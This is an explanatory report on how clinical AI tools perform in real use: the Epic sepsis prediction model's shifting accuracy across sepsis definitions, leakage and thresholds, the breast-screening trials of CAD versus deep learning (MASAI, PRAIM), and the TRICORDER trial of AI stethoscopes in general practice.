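The model correctly flagged 843 patients, but doctors were already treating most of them. Only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

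Epic disputed the findings. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company's argument that the threshold was low, suitable for a rapid-response team willing to check many patients, and that a hospital has to tune the model before using it. Epic also presented the 183 patients as a success, because the model is meant to find people doctors might otherwise miss.

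Michigan's choice of threshold cannot explain the low AUC, which summarises performance at every threshold. The choice was also within Epic's recommended range, and with a higher threshold the tool would have missed even more than the two-thirds of cases it did miss. Epic's point about the 183 patients is stronger than its complaint about the threshold, because a tool that finds only a few overlooked patients can still be worth having if staff can cope with all the other alerts.

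Epic released a revised version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 still used the original (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

### What counts as sepsis

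No single test shows whether a patient has sepsis, so testers need a rule for deciding which patients had it and when it began. For its original model, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated its start to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that this trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. He thought Epic had used the wrong definition, but not that it had made a mistake in its analysis.

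In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the revised version on 198,494 patient encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts. They scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis to measure how much the definition matters.

| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUC | Median time from arrival to sepsis |
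|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 4.1 hours |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 5.8 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 1.7 hours |

The same software could be advertised with an AUC of 0.94 or 0.85, depending on the definition of sepsis used. SEP-1 gave the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct. At the thresholds that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value was 6.8% for SEP-1 and 11.4% for Sepsis-3, mainly because fewer patients met the SEP-1 definition.

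In the version of Sepsis-3 usually applied to electronic records, a patient has sepsis only if a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. If nobody recognises a case, the patient counts as healthy and a correct warning counts as a false alarm. The label can also come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics, which was on average 7 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3. A tool that gave four hours' warning of Sepsis-3 would still be three hours later than the clinicians' average choice.

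A model can also appear less accurate at a new site because sepsis is labelled differently there. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues trained a different model on American intensive-care records and tested it in Berlin, where the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.67. The Berlin records contained no culture results, so the researchers counted an infection as suspected if doctors gave antibiotics for at least three days. That substitution, rather than differences between the patients, may explain some of the fall.

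### Warnings that come after the doctor has acted

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics, often before the patient meets a formal definition of sepsis. The original Epic model used antibiotics as an input, so an antibiotic order could raise the score. A test that included scores from after the order would credit the model with detecting sepsis that the doctor already suspected. Researchers call this label leakage. Jenna Wiens, who studied the effect at Michigan, suspects that several of the model's inputs reflect doctors' suspicions, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

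In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) scored the original model on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, using three different cut-off points. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
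|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

By the last measure, the model was no better than guessing. But leakage does not explain the whole fall. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used mainly vital signs, nurses' assessments and patient history. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, because there is less information about a patient early in a stay. The method may also have lowered the last figure, because it used each patient's highest score. Patients who never had such orders had their whole stay to reach a high score, while most patients with sepsis had only the hours before the first order.

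The revised version does much better on this test. Its AUC was 0.80 to 0.90 across four health systems when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. That is only slightly below its usual 0.82 to 0.92. At Mass General Brigham, however, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first lactate test.

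### One result per stay, or one per score

A patient who stays for a week receives hundreds of scores, but most studies reduce them to one result per stay, usually the highest. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared this method with an hourly one on 31,951 stays at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. For the hourly method, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight.

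The revised Epic model had an AUC of 0.86 and produced 6 false alerts for every true one when evaluated per stay, but had an AUC of 0.62 and produced 24 false alerts for every true one when evaluated hour by hour. The per-stay method counts repeated false alerts about one patient only once and ignores alerts that come too early in patients who later develop sepsis.

Other studies of the revised version found a smaller drop. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC fell only from 0.89 to 0.84 when researchers assessed each score over the eight hours that followed it. The difference probably arises because Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, and high scores were also most common soon after arrival. This pattern raises the AUC if testers pool all the hours, but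 not if they compare patients at the same hour after admission.

The time window can change the result just as much. In Houston, 7.6% of the original model's alerts were correct if sepsis had to begin within six hours, compared with 31.4% if sepsis at any point in the stay counted, although half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun.

A per-stay result is suitable if the hospital will use the tool once per patient, for example to decide whom to put on a watchlist. If the tool interrupts nurses with alerts throughout the day, the hospital needs to know what fraction of those alerts are correct.

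### Choosing the threshold

A study at five hospitals found that Epic's original model was more accurate at thresholds of 8 to 10 but missed more cases and warned later than two older scoring systems, TechTarget reports. Epic replied that most of its customers used thresholds several points lower, which would give earlier alerts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*. In 2021 it had criticised Michigan's threshold for being too low. Both replies are correct but incomplete, because raising the threshold leads to more missed cases and later alerts, while lowering it leads to more false alerts. Reducing both missed cases and false alerts requires a model that ranks patients by risk more accurately.

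Hospitals also cannot safely copy each other's alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the revised version, Michigan would have needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta one of 37. Wong and colleagues worked out these thresholds after seeing the results. A hospital has to choose its threshold in advance and should then check it on later patients, because a threshold that catches exactly 60% of cases in one period will catch a different share in the next.

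### How the revised version performed at new sites

Wong and colleagues tested the revised version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, using live data collected just after each had introduced it. Epic's own tests had produced AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. The independent tests produced AUCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, so this time accuracy largely held up. The revised version outperformed the original at every site. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, its positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

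These four systems all retrained the model on their own patients, so the study tested Epic's method of building a local model more than a finished product. Tufts used the version without local retraining and still found an AUC of 0.86, measured per stay, which suggests retraining is not the only reason for the improvement.

However, the contrast with the 0.63 from 2021 exaggerates the progress. The newer studies included emergency-department visits, most of which end with the patient going home, and those patients are easy to tell apart from people with sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. Even the original model had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the patients in the 2026 study. Performance also depends on the kind of hospital. The original model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more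 cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, and the revised version was weaker at the two large referral centres than at the other two health systems.

According to Wong and colleagues, the reported performance of three rival tools, COMPOSER, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System and Sepsis Watch, has generally been better than that of the revised Epic model. In *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*, Halamka and Cerrato (2022) concluded from two studies that sepsis algorithms may be ready for routine use. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the revised Epic model reduced deaths. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which patients with sepsis received antibiotics no sooner when their hospital used the original model.

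### A silent trial, step by step

The Mass General Brigham study was a silent trial, which the hospitals ran before deciding whether to use the tool.

1. The team matched each of the model's inputs to the corresponding field in the hospitals' own records.
2. They retrained the model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023 and then froze it.
3. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult patient at nine hospitals every 15 minutes. The system stored the scores without showing them to clinicians.
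4. The team used the records to work out who had developed sepsis and when, and reviewed 35 patients' records to check that their rules worked.
5. They calculated accuracy per stay and per score, for each type of ward and each week, and again using only scores from before treatment.

The breakdown by ward type could help a hospital decide where to switch on the alerts. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

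Running a tool on live data also shows what information it has when it makes each prediction. Stored records may show when a nurse measured a patient's blood pressure, but a live tool can't use the reading until someone enters it. If that takes two hours, a test on stored records could give the tool the reading two hours too early.

Missing inputs can matter even more. Epic advises against relying on the revised version's scores during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis definition in that hour without a blood count, who made up between 10% and 30% of patients with sepsis, depending on the site. The share was highest at Michigan, where catching 60% of the remaining cases meant catching only about 42% of all cases. Tuttle and colleagues excluded 119 stays in which the first score came only when sepsis began. These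 exclusions are reasonable in a study of how well the scores predict sepsis, but a hospital should count the excluded cases as ones the tool could not have caught in time.

### Alerts on one ward

Silent data also let a hospital estimate the workload before any alert reaches its staff. Suppose a ward treats 1,000 patients a year and matches Michigan's figures in the 2026 study, where 4.1% of patients developed sepsis and the tool had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 83%. Of the 41 patients with sepsis, the tool flags 25 and misses 16. It also flags 163 of the other 959. Staff therefore check 188 patients to find 25 cases, or seven to eight patients per case.

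That assumes one alert per patient. A tool that scores every patient on a 30-bed ward every 15 minutes produces 2,880 scores a day. At Michigan, about 4% of scores not followed by sepsis within 12 hours were above the threshold. On this ward, that would be about 115 false warnings a day.

Many of the 115 warnings would concern the same people, since 4% of the scores on a 30-bed ward is equivalent to about one patient being above the threshold all day. If one patient accounted for all of them, silencing repeat alerts for eight hours after each warning would reduce the total to three or four. If many patients crossed the threshold briefly, more would remain.

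Silencing alerts can also make them less accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence at Tufts, the hourly AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing. They suggest that early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, suppressed alerts that would have come closer to its onset. A hospital should therefore test the silencing rule together with the model.

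### Monitoring after launch

Once the alerts are live, no single number can show whether the tool still works.

| What to track | What a change might mean |
|---|---|
| Share of patients with missing scores or inputs | A broken data feed or a new laboratory system |
| Alerts per 100 patients | A different mix of patients |
| AUC and positive predictive value before treatment | The model no longer fits current patients or practice |
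| Share of alerts that staff act on, and time from alert to antibiotics | Staff have stopped trusting the alerts |
| Deaths from sepsis, and antibiotics given to patients without it | The tool is helping or causing harm |

Dutta and colleagues recalculated the AUC every week and found no decline, but their trial lasted less than six months. The workload from alerts can also change while the AUC stays stable. Kamran and colleagues cite research in which the original model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had Covid-19, but produced very different numbers of alerts for the two groups.

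Live alerts also change the data the hospital uses to check them. For example, a tool might flag 100 patients, 20 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent five of those cases, which the records then count as false alarms. The alerts also prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for ten patients whose organs are failing for some other reason, and those ten now meet the Sepsis-3 definition. The records show 25 correct alerts instead of 20, so the tool appears more accurate even though it has not changed.

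Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of distortion may have inflated their results. They give two reasons for thinking the effect was small: the rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals introduced the revised version, and staff had already been receiving alerts from the original. Both are reassuring, but the rate could also have stayed steady because prevented cases and extra diagnoses cancelled each other out.

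A hospital could ask doctors who don't know which patients had alerts to review a random sample of records. This would reduce the problem of extra diagnoses, but the reviewers still could not identify the cases that early treatment had prevented. To estimate their number, the hospital could withhold alerts for a random group of patients and compare the outcomes. Few hospitals would readily do that with a tool they already rely on. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but could not because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

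## Breast-cancer screening: one generation of tools failed in the field and the next succeeded

Breast-screening tools are easier to test than sepsis-prediction tools, because a biopsy shows whether a woman has cancer and cancer registries record tumours that screening missed. Radiologists have used two generations of software to help them read mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. US clinics widely adopted the first, computer-aided detection (CAD), but large studies of routine practice found that it did not make radiologists more accurate. The second generation uses deep learning. In a Swedish randomised trial, radiologists using it found more cancers with 44% fewer readings.

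### What a reader study measures

In a reader study, radiologists read a set of stored mammograms with and without the software, often several weeks apart so that they forget the images. The researchers already know which women had cancer, so they can calculate sensitivity and specificity for each reading.

Screening finds about five cancers per 1,000 women, so a test set with 100 cancers would need about 20,000 ordinary mammograms. Researchers avoid this by enriching the set, for example by mixing 100 cancers with 100 normal mammograms. But Evans and colleagues' experiment with planted mammograms suggests that radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare, so results from an enriched set may not hold in ordinary screening.

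### Computer-aided detection in routine use

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram that look suspicious, and the radiologist decides whether any of them needs further tests. The FDA approved the CAD system ImageChecker in June 1998, according to Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*. An FDA medical officer had told the agency's advisers that the system could mark 31% to 44% more potentially positive mammograms than radiologists were then identifying, as The Gray Sheet reported in *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*.

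A CAD mark helps only if the radiologist acts on it. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) point out that the early studies supporting CAD were laboratory tests of how well the software marked cancers on selected mammograms. That is a weaker test than a reader study, which at least includes the radiologist's decision.

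In 2001, US radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

Two studies then compared results with and without CAD in ordinary clinics. *Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) analysed 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which introduced CAD during the study. Lehman and colleagues analysed 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, about four-fifths of them read with CAD.

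| Measure | 2007 study, before CAD | 2007 study, with CAD | 2015 study, without CAD | 2015 study, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The higher sensitivity in the 2007 study could easily be due to chance, but the fall in specificity was statistically significant. With CAD, radiologists recalled 32% more women for further tests, and 20% more had a biopsy, according to *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), a press release from the US National Institutes of Health. Across all 43 facilities, the AUC was 0.87 with CAD and 0.92 without it.

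In the 2015 study, CAD did not improve sensitivity or specificity or increase the number of cancers found, even after the researchers excluded each radiologist's first year with it. Among 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83% with it and 90% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup result. Radiologists may also have used CAD more often for difficult mammograms, since the study did not assign it at random.

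Some evidence was more favourable. Yee, in *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, reports a 2008 study in which sensitivity rose with only a small increase in recalls. *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) reports a randomised trial of 31,057 women in England. One reader with CAD found virtually the same number of cancers as two readers without it. Two readers normally find more cancers than one reader, so CAD may have helped the single reader. However, the trial had no group with a single unaided reader, so it could not measure how much the software contributed.

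### Why the laboratory results did not carry over

The number of false marks is one likely reason, because radiologists who dismiss hundreds of them will probably dismiss some correct marks too. Lehman and colleagues consider an optimistic case in which CAD reveals one otherwise missed cancer per 1,000 women. To find it, radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks, or two to four per woman. If half the women in a test set have cancer, that rate gives four to eight false marks for every cancer in the set. At five cancers per 1,000 women, it gives 400 to 800. NIH gives a higher estimate of about 2,000 false marks for each cancer that the software marks.

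CAD can also mislead radiologists by leaving an abnormality unmarked. Lehman and colleagues cite a reader study in which radiologists were less likely to report certain visible abnormalities if CAD had not marked them. A test that counts only the cancers CAD helps to find would miss this effect.

In some early clinical studies, radiologists recorded a decision, immediately looked at the software's marks, and then recorded a second decision. This method counts the extra cancers found with the marks, but it assumes that the first reading is as careful as it would be without the software. Radiologists who know that marks are coming may look less carefully at first, which would make CAD appear more useful than it is.

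CAD may also have been better at finding the less dangerous cancers. In the 2015 study, radiologists using it found more ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts), with 1.2 cases per 1,000 against 0.9 without it. They did not find more invasive cancers, which have spread into surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers never become dangerous, so finding more of them may lead to unnecessary treatment.

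### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a complete screening workflow. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial's software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it.

1. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two.
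2. The radiologist saw the risk score and read the images.
3. For scores of 8 to 10, the radiologist then switched on marks that showed suspicious areas.
4. The software flagged the riskiest 1% or so, and the instructions were to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
5. Radiologists could take difficult cases to a meeting where two of them decided together.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites, and 172 opted out. A computer randomly assigned the rest to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The 16 radiologists read images from both groups, rolling a die before each session to choose which group to read. They knew which group they were reading, so they may have read more carefully in one than in the other.

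Because only one radiologist, instead of two, would read the mammograms of most women in the AI group, the researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women. They could have stopped the trial if radiologists in the AI group were finding only three cancers per 1,000 women. The trial continued because they found 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 in the other group, as Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

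Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) gave the screening results for all the women in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

| Result | AI-supported screening (53,043 women) | Double reading without AI (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Invasive cancers | 270 | 217 |
| In situ cancers | 68 | 45 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
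| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The detection rate was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), and the false-positive rate was almost unchanged. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, and detection of the lowest-grade ductal carcinoma in situ did not increase. The researchers did not time the radiologists, so the 44% reduction in readings may not mean 44% less time.

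Software failures left a few hundred women in the AI group without a score. These women received ordinary double reading, but the researchers still counted them in the AI group. This was the right choice, since a clinic that buys the software will have failures too.

### Interval cancers and the 20% margin

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. Lång and colleagues cite research in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram.

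They are a harder test than the number of cancers found because harmless cancers cannot improve the result. Some cancers would never have caused symptoms, and finding them (overdiagnosis) raises the detection rate without helping anyone. It also raises measured sensitivity:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

In MASAI, sensitivity was 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5% with AI and 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8% without it. But if all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and the AI group had still had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity would have risen to 78.4% with no benefit to the women. The types of cancer found make this extreme case unlikely, but only the interval cancers can show whether screening missed fewer dangerous tumours.

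Interval cancers are also rare and take years to appear, so MASAI needed about 100,000 women for its non-inferiority test, which determines whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin. Because AI would save so much work, the researchers chose a margin of 20% more interval cancers, or about 19 extra cases in the AI group. The AI group would pass if the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of its interval-cancer rate to the control group's rate lay below 1.20.

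Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The interval-cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The ratio's confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed.

The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a press release published by ecancer, says that AI cut them by 12%, but the data are also compatible with an 18% increase. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming it. The AI group had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but by a rough calculation even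 that difference could be due to chance.

Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening round would probably have found many of the other 65, in which case AI brought the diagnosis forward. Others may have been harmless, and some of the difference may be due to chance. Results from that round should help to separate these explanations, because earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find.

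Retrospective tests could have led a buyer to expect a larger effect. When researchers ran the same version of the software on stored mammograms, it gave the top score of 10 to the screening mammograms that preceded 45% of interval cancers. But a high score prevents an interval cancer only if a radiologist recalls the woman and further tests find the tumour. In the first 80,000 women, radiologists recalled about 14% of those with a score of 10. Recalling all of them would have caused far more false alarms, since only one in 14 had a cancer that screening found.

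### Routine use in Germany

MASAI used radiologists from one screening unit, one make of mammography machine and one AI system. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women, 119 radiologists, 12 sites and machines from five manufacturers. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the AI software used in PRAIM.

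Two radiologists still read every mammogram. The software labelled more than half of the examinations "normal". If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. Because the alert appeared only after the radiologist's judgement, the radiologist could form an opinion before seeing the software's.

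Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and their choices biased the comparison. Some used the AI viewer to read the examinations labelled "normal" and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because it had better zoom. The group without AI therefore included more of the suspicious cases.

Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan. They estimated the probability *e* that a given pair of radiologists would use the AI viewer for an examination, depending on whether the software had labelled it "normal". They gave each examination read with AI a weight of 1 − *e* and each examination read without AI a weight of *e*. If a pair used AI for 90% of their "normal" examinations, each of the "normal" examinations they read with AI counted for 0.1 and each one they read without it counted for 0.9. The kinds of examination that were about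 equally likely to be read with or without AI therefore had the most influence.

| Result per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, the detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjustment more than doubled the difference in detection and reversed the difference in recalls, so the conclusions depend heavily on it. Eisemann and colleagues checked the adjustment with a placebo analysis, which should have found no effect, and got a difference of 0.8%. That small difference is reassuring, but its confidence interval ran from about −10% to +12%, so bias could still account for part of the 17.6%.

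The safety net gives more direct evidence. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

PRAIM supports the claim that radiologists at many ordinary sites can use such software without a large rise in recalls. It also makes a gain in detection plausible, but it cannot establish the size of that gain as firmly as a randomised trial could. More than half of the adjusted increase in detection was ductal carcinoma in situ, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern than in MASAI. There are no interval-cancer results yet.

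### When the AI is wrong

Neither study planted errors, but Dratsch, Chen and colleagues did in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), the experiment in which radiologists followed many of the wrong suggestions from a supposed AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Even moderately experienced radiologists chose the right category for only 25% of mammograms when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 81% when it was right.

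The experiment had no round without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, so it cannot show how many of these errors the radiologists would have made anyway. Only five of the 27 radiologists were in the most experienced group.

A newer experiment included an unaided round and used a commercial tool's own mistakes. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted 60 selected cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. For cancers that the tool had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at these images slightly less intensively. When the tool marked something harmless, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The harm came from missing marks, as in the reader study of CAD.

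MASAI's results combine the cancers that AI helped radiologists find with those it led them to overlook, so the trial could have detected automation bias only if the bias had outweighed the software's benefits. As a rough illustration, retrospective studies suggest that up to 13% of the cancers radiologists find have a score below 10, which would be about 34 of the 262 cancers in the group without AI. If low scores reduced detection of such cancers as much as in the newer experiment, radiologists would miss about 15 of them, but the trial would still have shown a large overall gain.

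Lång and colleagues argue that automation bias did no apparent harm in MASAI because false positives did not increase. This is evidence that radiologists did not simply accept the software's false alarms, but not that they caught the cancers it scored too low. Other figures from the safety check are more relevant to those cancers. Radiologists in the AI group found 36 cancers with scores of 1 to 9, compared with the 20 to 26 that would be expected, based on the retrospective studies, among the cancers found without AI. However, 30 of the 36 had scores of 8 or 9, for which the software could also display marks. Radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, so the result is much less informative about that range.

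A better check would be to run the software on the stored mammograms from the group without AI, then compare how many cancers radiologists had found in each group's low-scoring examinations. This comparison still would not isolate automation bias, because low-scoring examinations in the AI group also had one reader instead of two. Researchers could separate the two effects by hiding the score from a random half of the single readers.

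Radiologists' reliance on AI may also change with experience. Cancer detection was 20% higher with AI in the first 80,000 women and 29% higher overall. Hernström and colleagues suggest this may be because radiologists learned to use the software and trusted it more. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence that AI is safe could lead radiologists to rely on it too much. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled "normal" and 30 seconds on those with no label. Spending less time on "normal" examinations may be sensible, but it would also make a wrong label harder to catch.

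### What changed between the two generations

| | Computer-aided detection in the US | AI in MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Marks on suspicious areas, most of them false | A risk score for every examination, with marks available only for the riskiest 30% or so |
| Role | An extra check on the radiologist's reading | Decides whether one or two radiologists read the images, and helps them find cancers |
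| Comparison | Radiologists without CAD | Two radiologists without AI |
| Main evidence | Laboratory studies, then observational studies after adoption had begun | A randomised trial with two years of follow-up |

The score may have helped partly by changing what radiologists expected to find. People tend to miss rare targets, and the score identifies a small group in which cancer is no longer rare. Screening found cancer in about one in 14 women with a score of 10, compared with one in 5,000 women with scores of 1 to 7. Lång and colleagues deliberately told radiologists the scores, hoping to make them more willing to recall high-risk women and less willing to recall low-risk ones.

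The tool and the workflow changed together, and the MASAI trial does not separate their effects. A more accurate tool might have achieved little in the old workflow, since randomised trials of AI stethoscopes and emergency-call software have found that accurate tools can change little. The result may also not transfer to the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to save. Recall rates also differed, at about 9% of women in the 2015 CAD study and 2% in MASAI.

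Many Swedish regions have started to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, but they may not all use the version that MASAI tested. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared that version with a newer one on stored Norwegian images. With the newer version, the share of cancers given the top score rose from 87% to 94% among those that radiologists had found at screening without the software, but stayed at about 45% among interval cancers, which they had missed.

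## AI stethoscopes and emergency calls: accurate tools that changed little

An AI stethoscope works only when a doctor decides to use it, whereas the software in the Swedish screening trial scored every mammogram automatically. When researchers supplied AI stethoscopes to 96 British general practices, most had stopped using them or rarely used them after a year, and heart failure diagnoses did not rise. Software in Copenhagen analysed emergency calls automatically, but dispatchers who saw its alerts recognised about as many cardiac arrests as those who didn't. Both tools had done well in accuracy tests.

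### What the stethoscope detects

In heart failure, the heart cannot pump blood around the body properly. British doctors diagnose more than 70% of cases only after an emergency hospital admission, although about half of those patients had symptoms or saw primary care staff beforehand, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*.

The device, made by the Californian company Eko Health, works as an ordinary stethoscope but also contains electrodes. A doctor holds it against the patient's chest for 15 seconds while it records the heart sounds and a simple electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. A smartphone app sends the recording to three algorithms, which give yes-or-no answers on three conditions:

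- weak pumping, in which the heart's main chamber pushes out 40% or less of its blood with each beat;
- atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of a stroke;
- disease of the heart valves.

Bachtiger, Petri and colleagues (2022), in *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence*, tested the weak-pumping algorithm on 1,050 patients attending London hospitals and clinics for a heart scan. The scans found weak pumping in 105 of them. The algorithm had a sensitivity of 84.8% and a specificity of 69.5% using one recording from the best position on the chest.

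When the later trial began, Imperial College London's *AI stethoscope rolled out to 100 GP clinics* quoted 91% and 80%. Those figures appear to come from a statistical model that the researchers had fitted on part of the same data to combine recordings from two positions. In the trial, doctors took a single recording.

The accuracy test also had favourable conditions. Fifteen trained operators made the recordings, and another doctor had already decided that each patient needed a scan. A more recent test of valve-disease detection, which Hinze describes in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, had a similar limitation because trained study coordinators, rather than GPs, operated the AI stethoscope. Its sensitivity was 92%, compared with 46% for an ordinary stethoscope. Only 13 patients had the disease, so the AI stethoscope detected 12 cases and the ordinary one detected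 6.

### The TRICORDER trial

In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 205 general practices to receive AI stethoscopes or continue with usual care. The 96 practices with stethoscopes had 701,933 registered patients, and the other 109 had 851,242. Doctors received one training session and a local guideline, and decided for themselves when to use the device.

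The main measure, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in patients' medical records, was 0.94 times as high in the stethoscope group as in the other group. The 95% confidence interval was 0.86 to 1.02, so at best, supplying the stethoscopes raised diagnoses by about 2%. The share of diagnoses made outside hospital did not change significantly either, and Hinze reports no significant rise in diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or valve disease.

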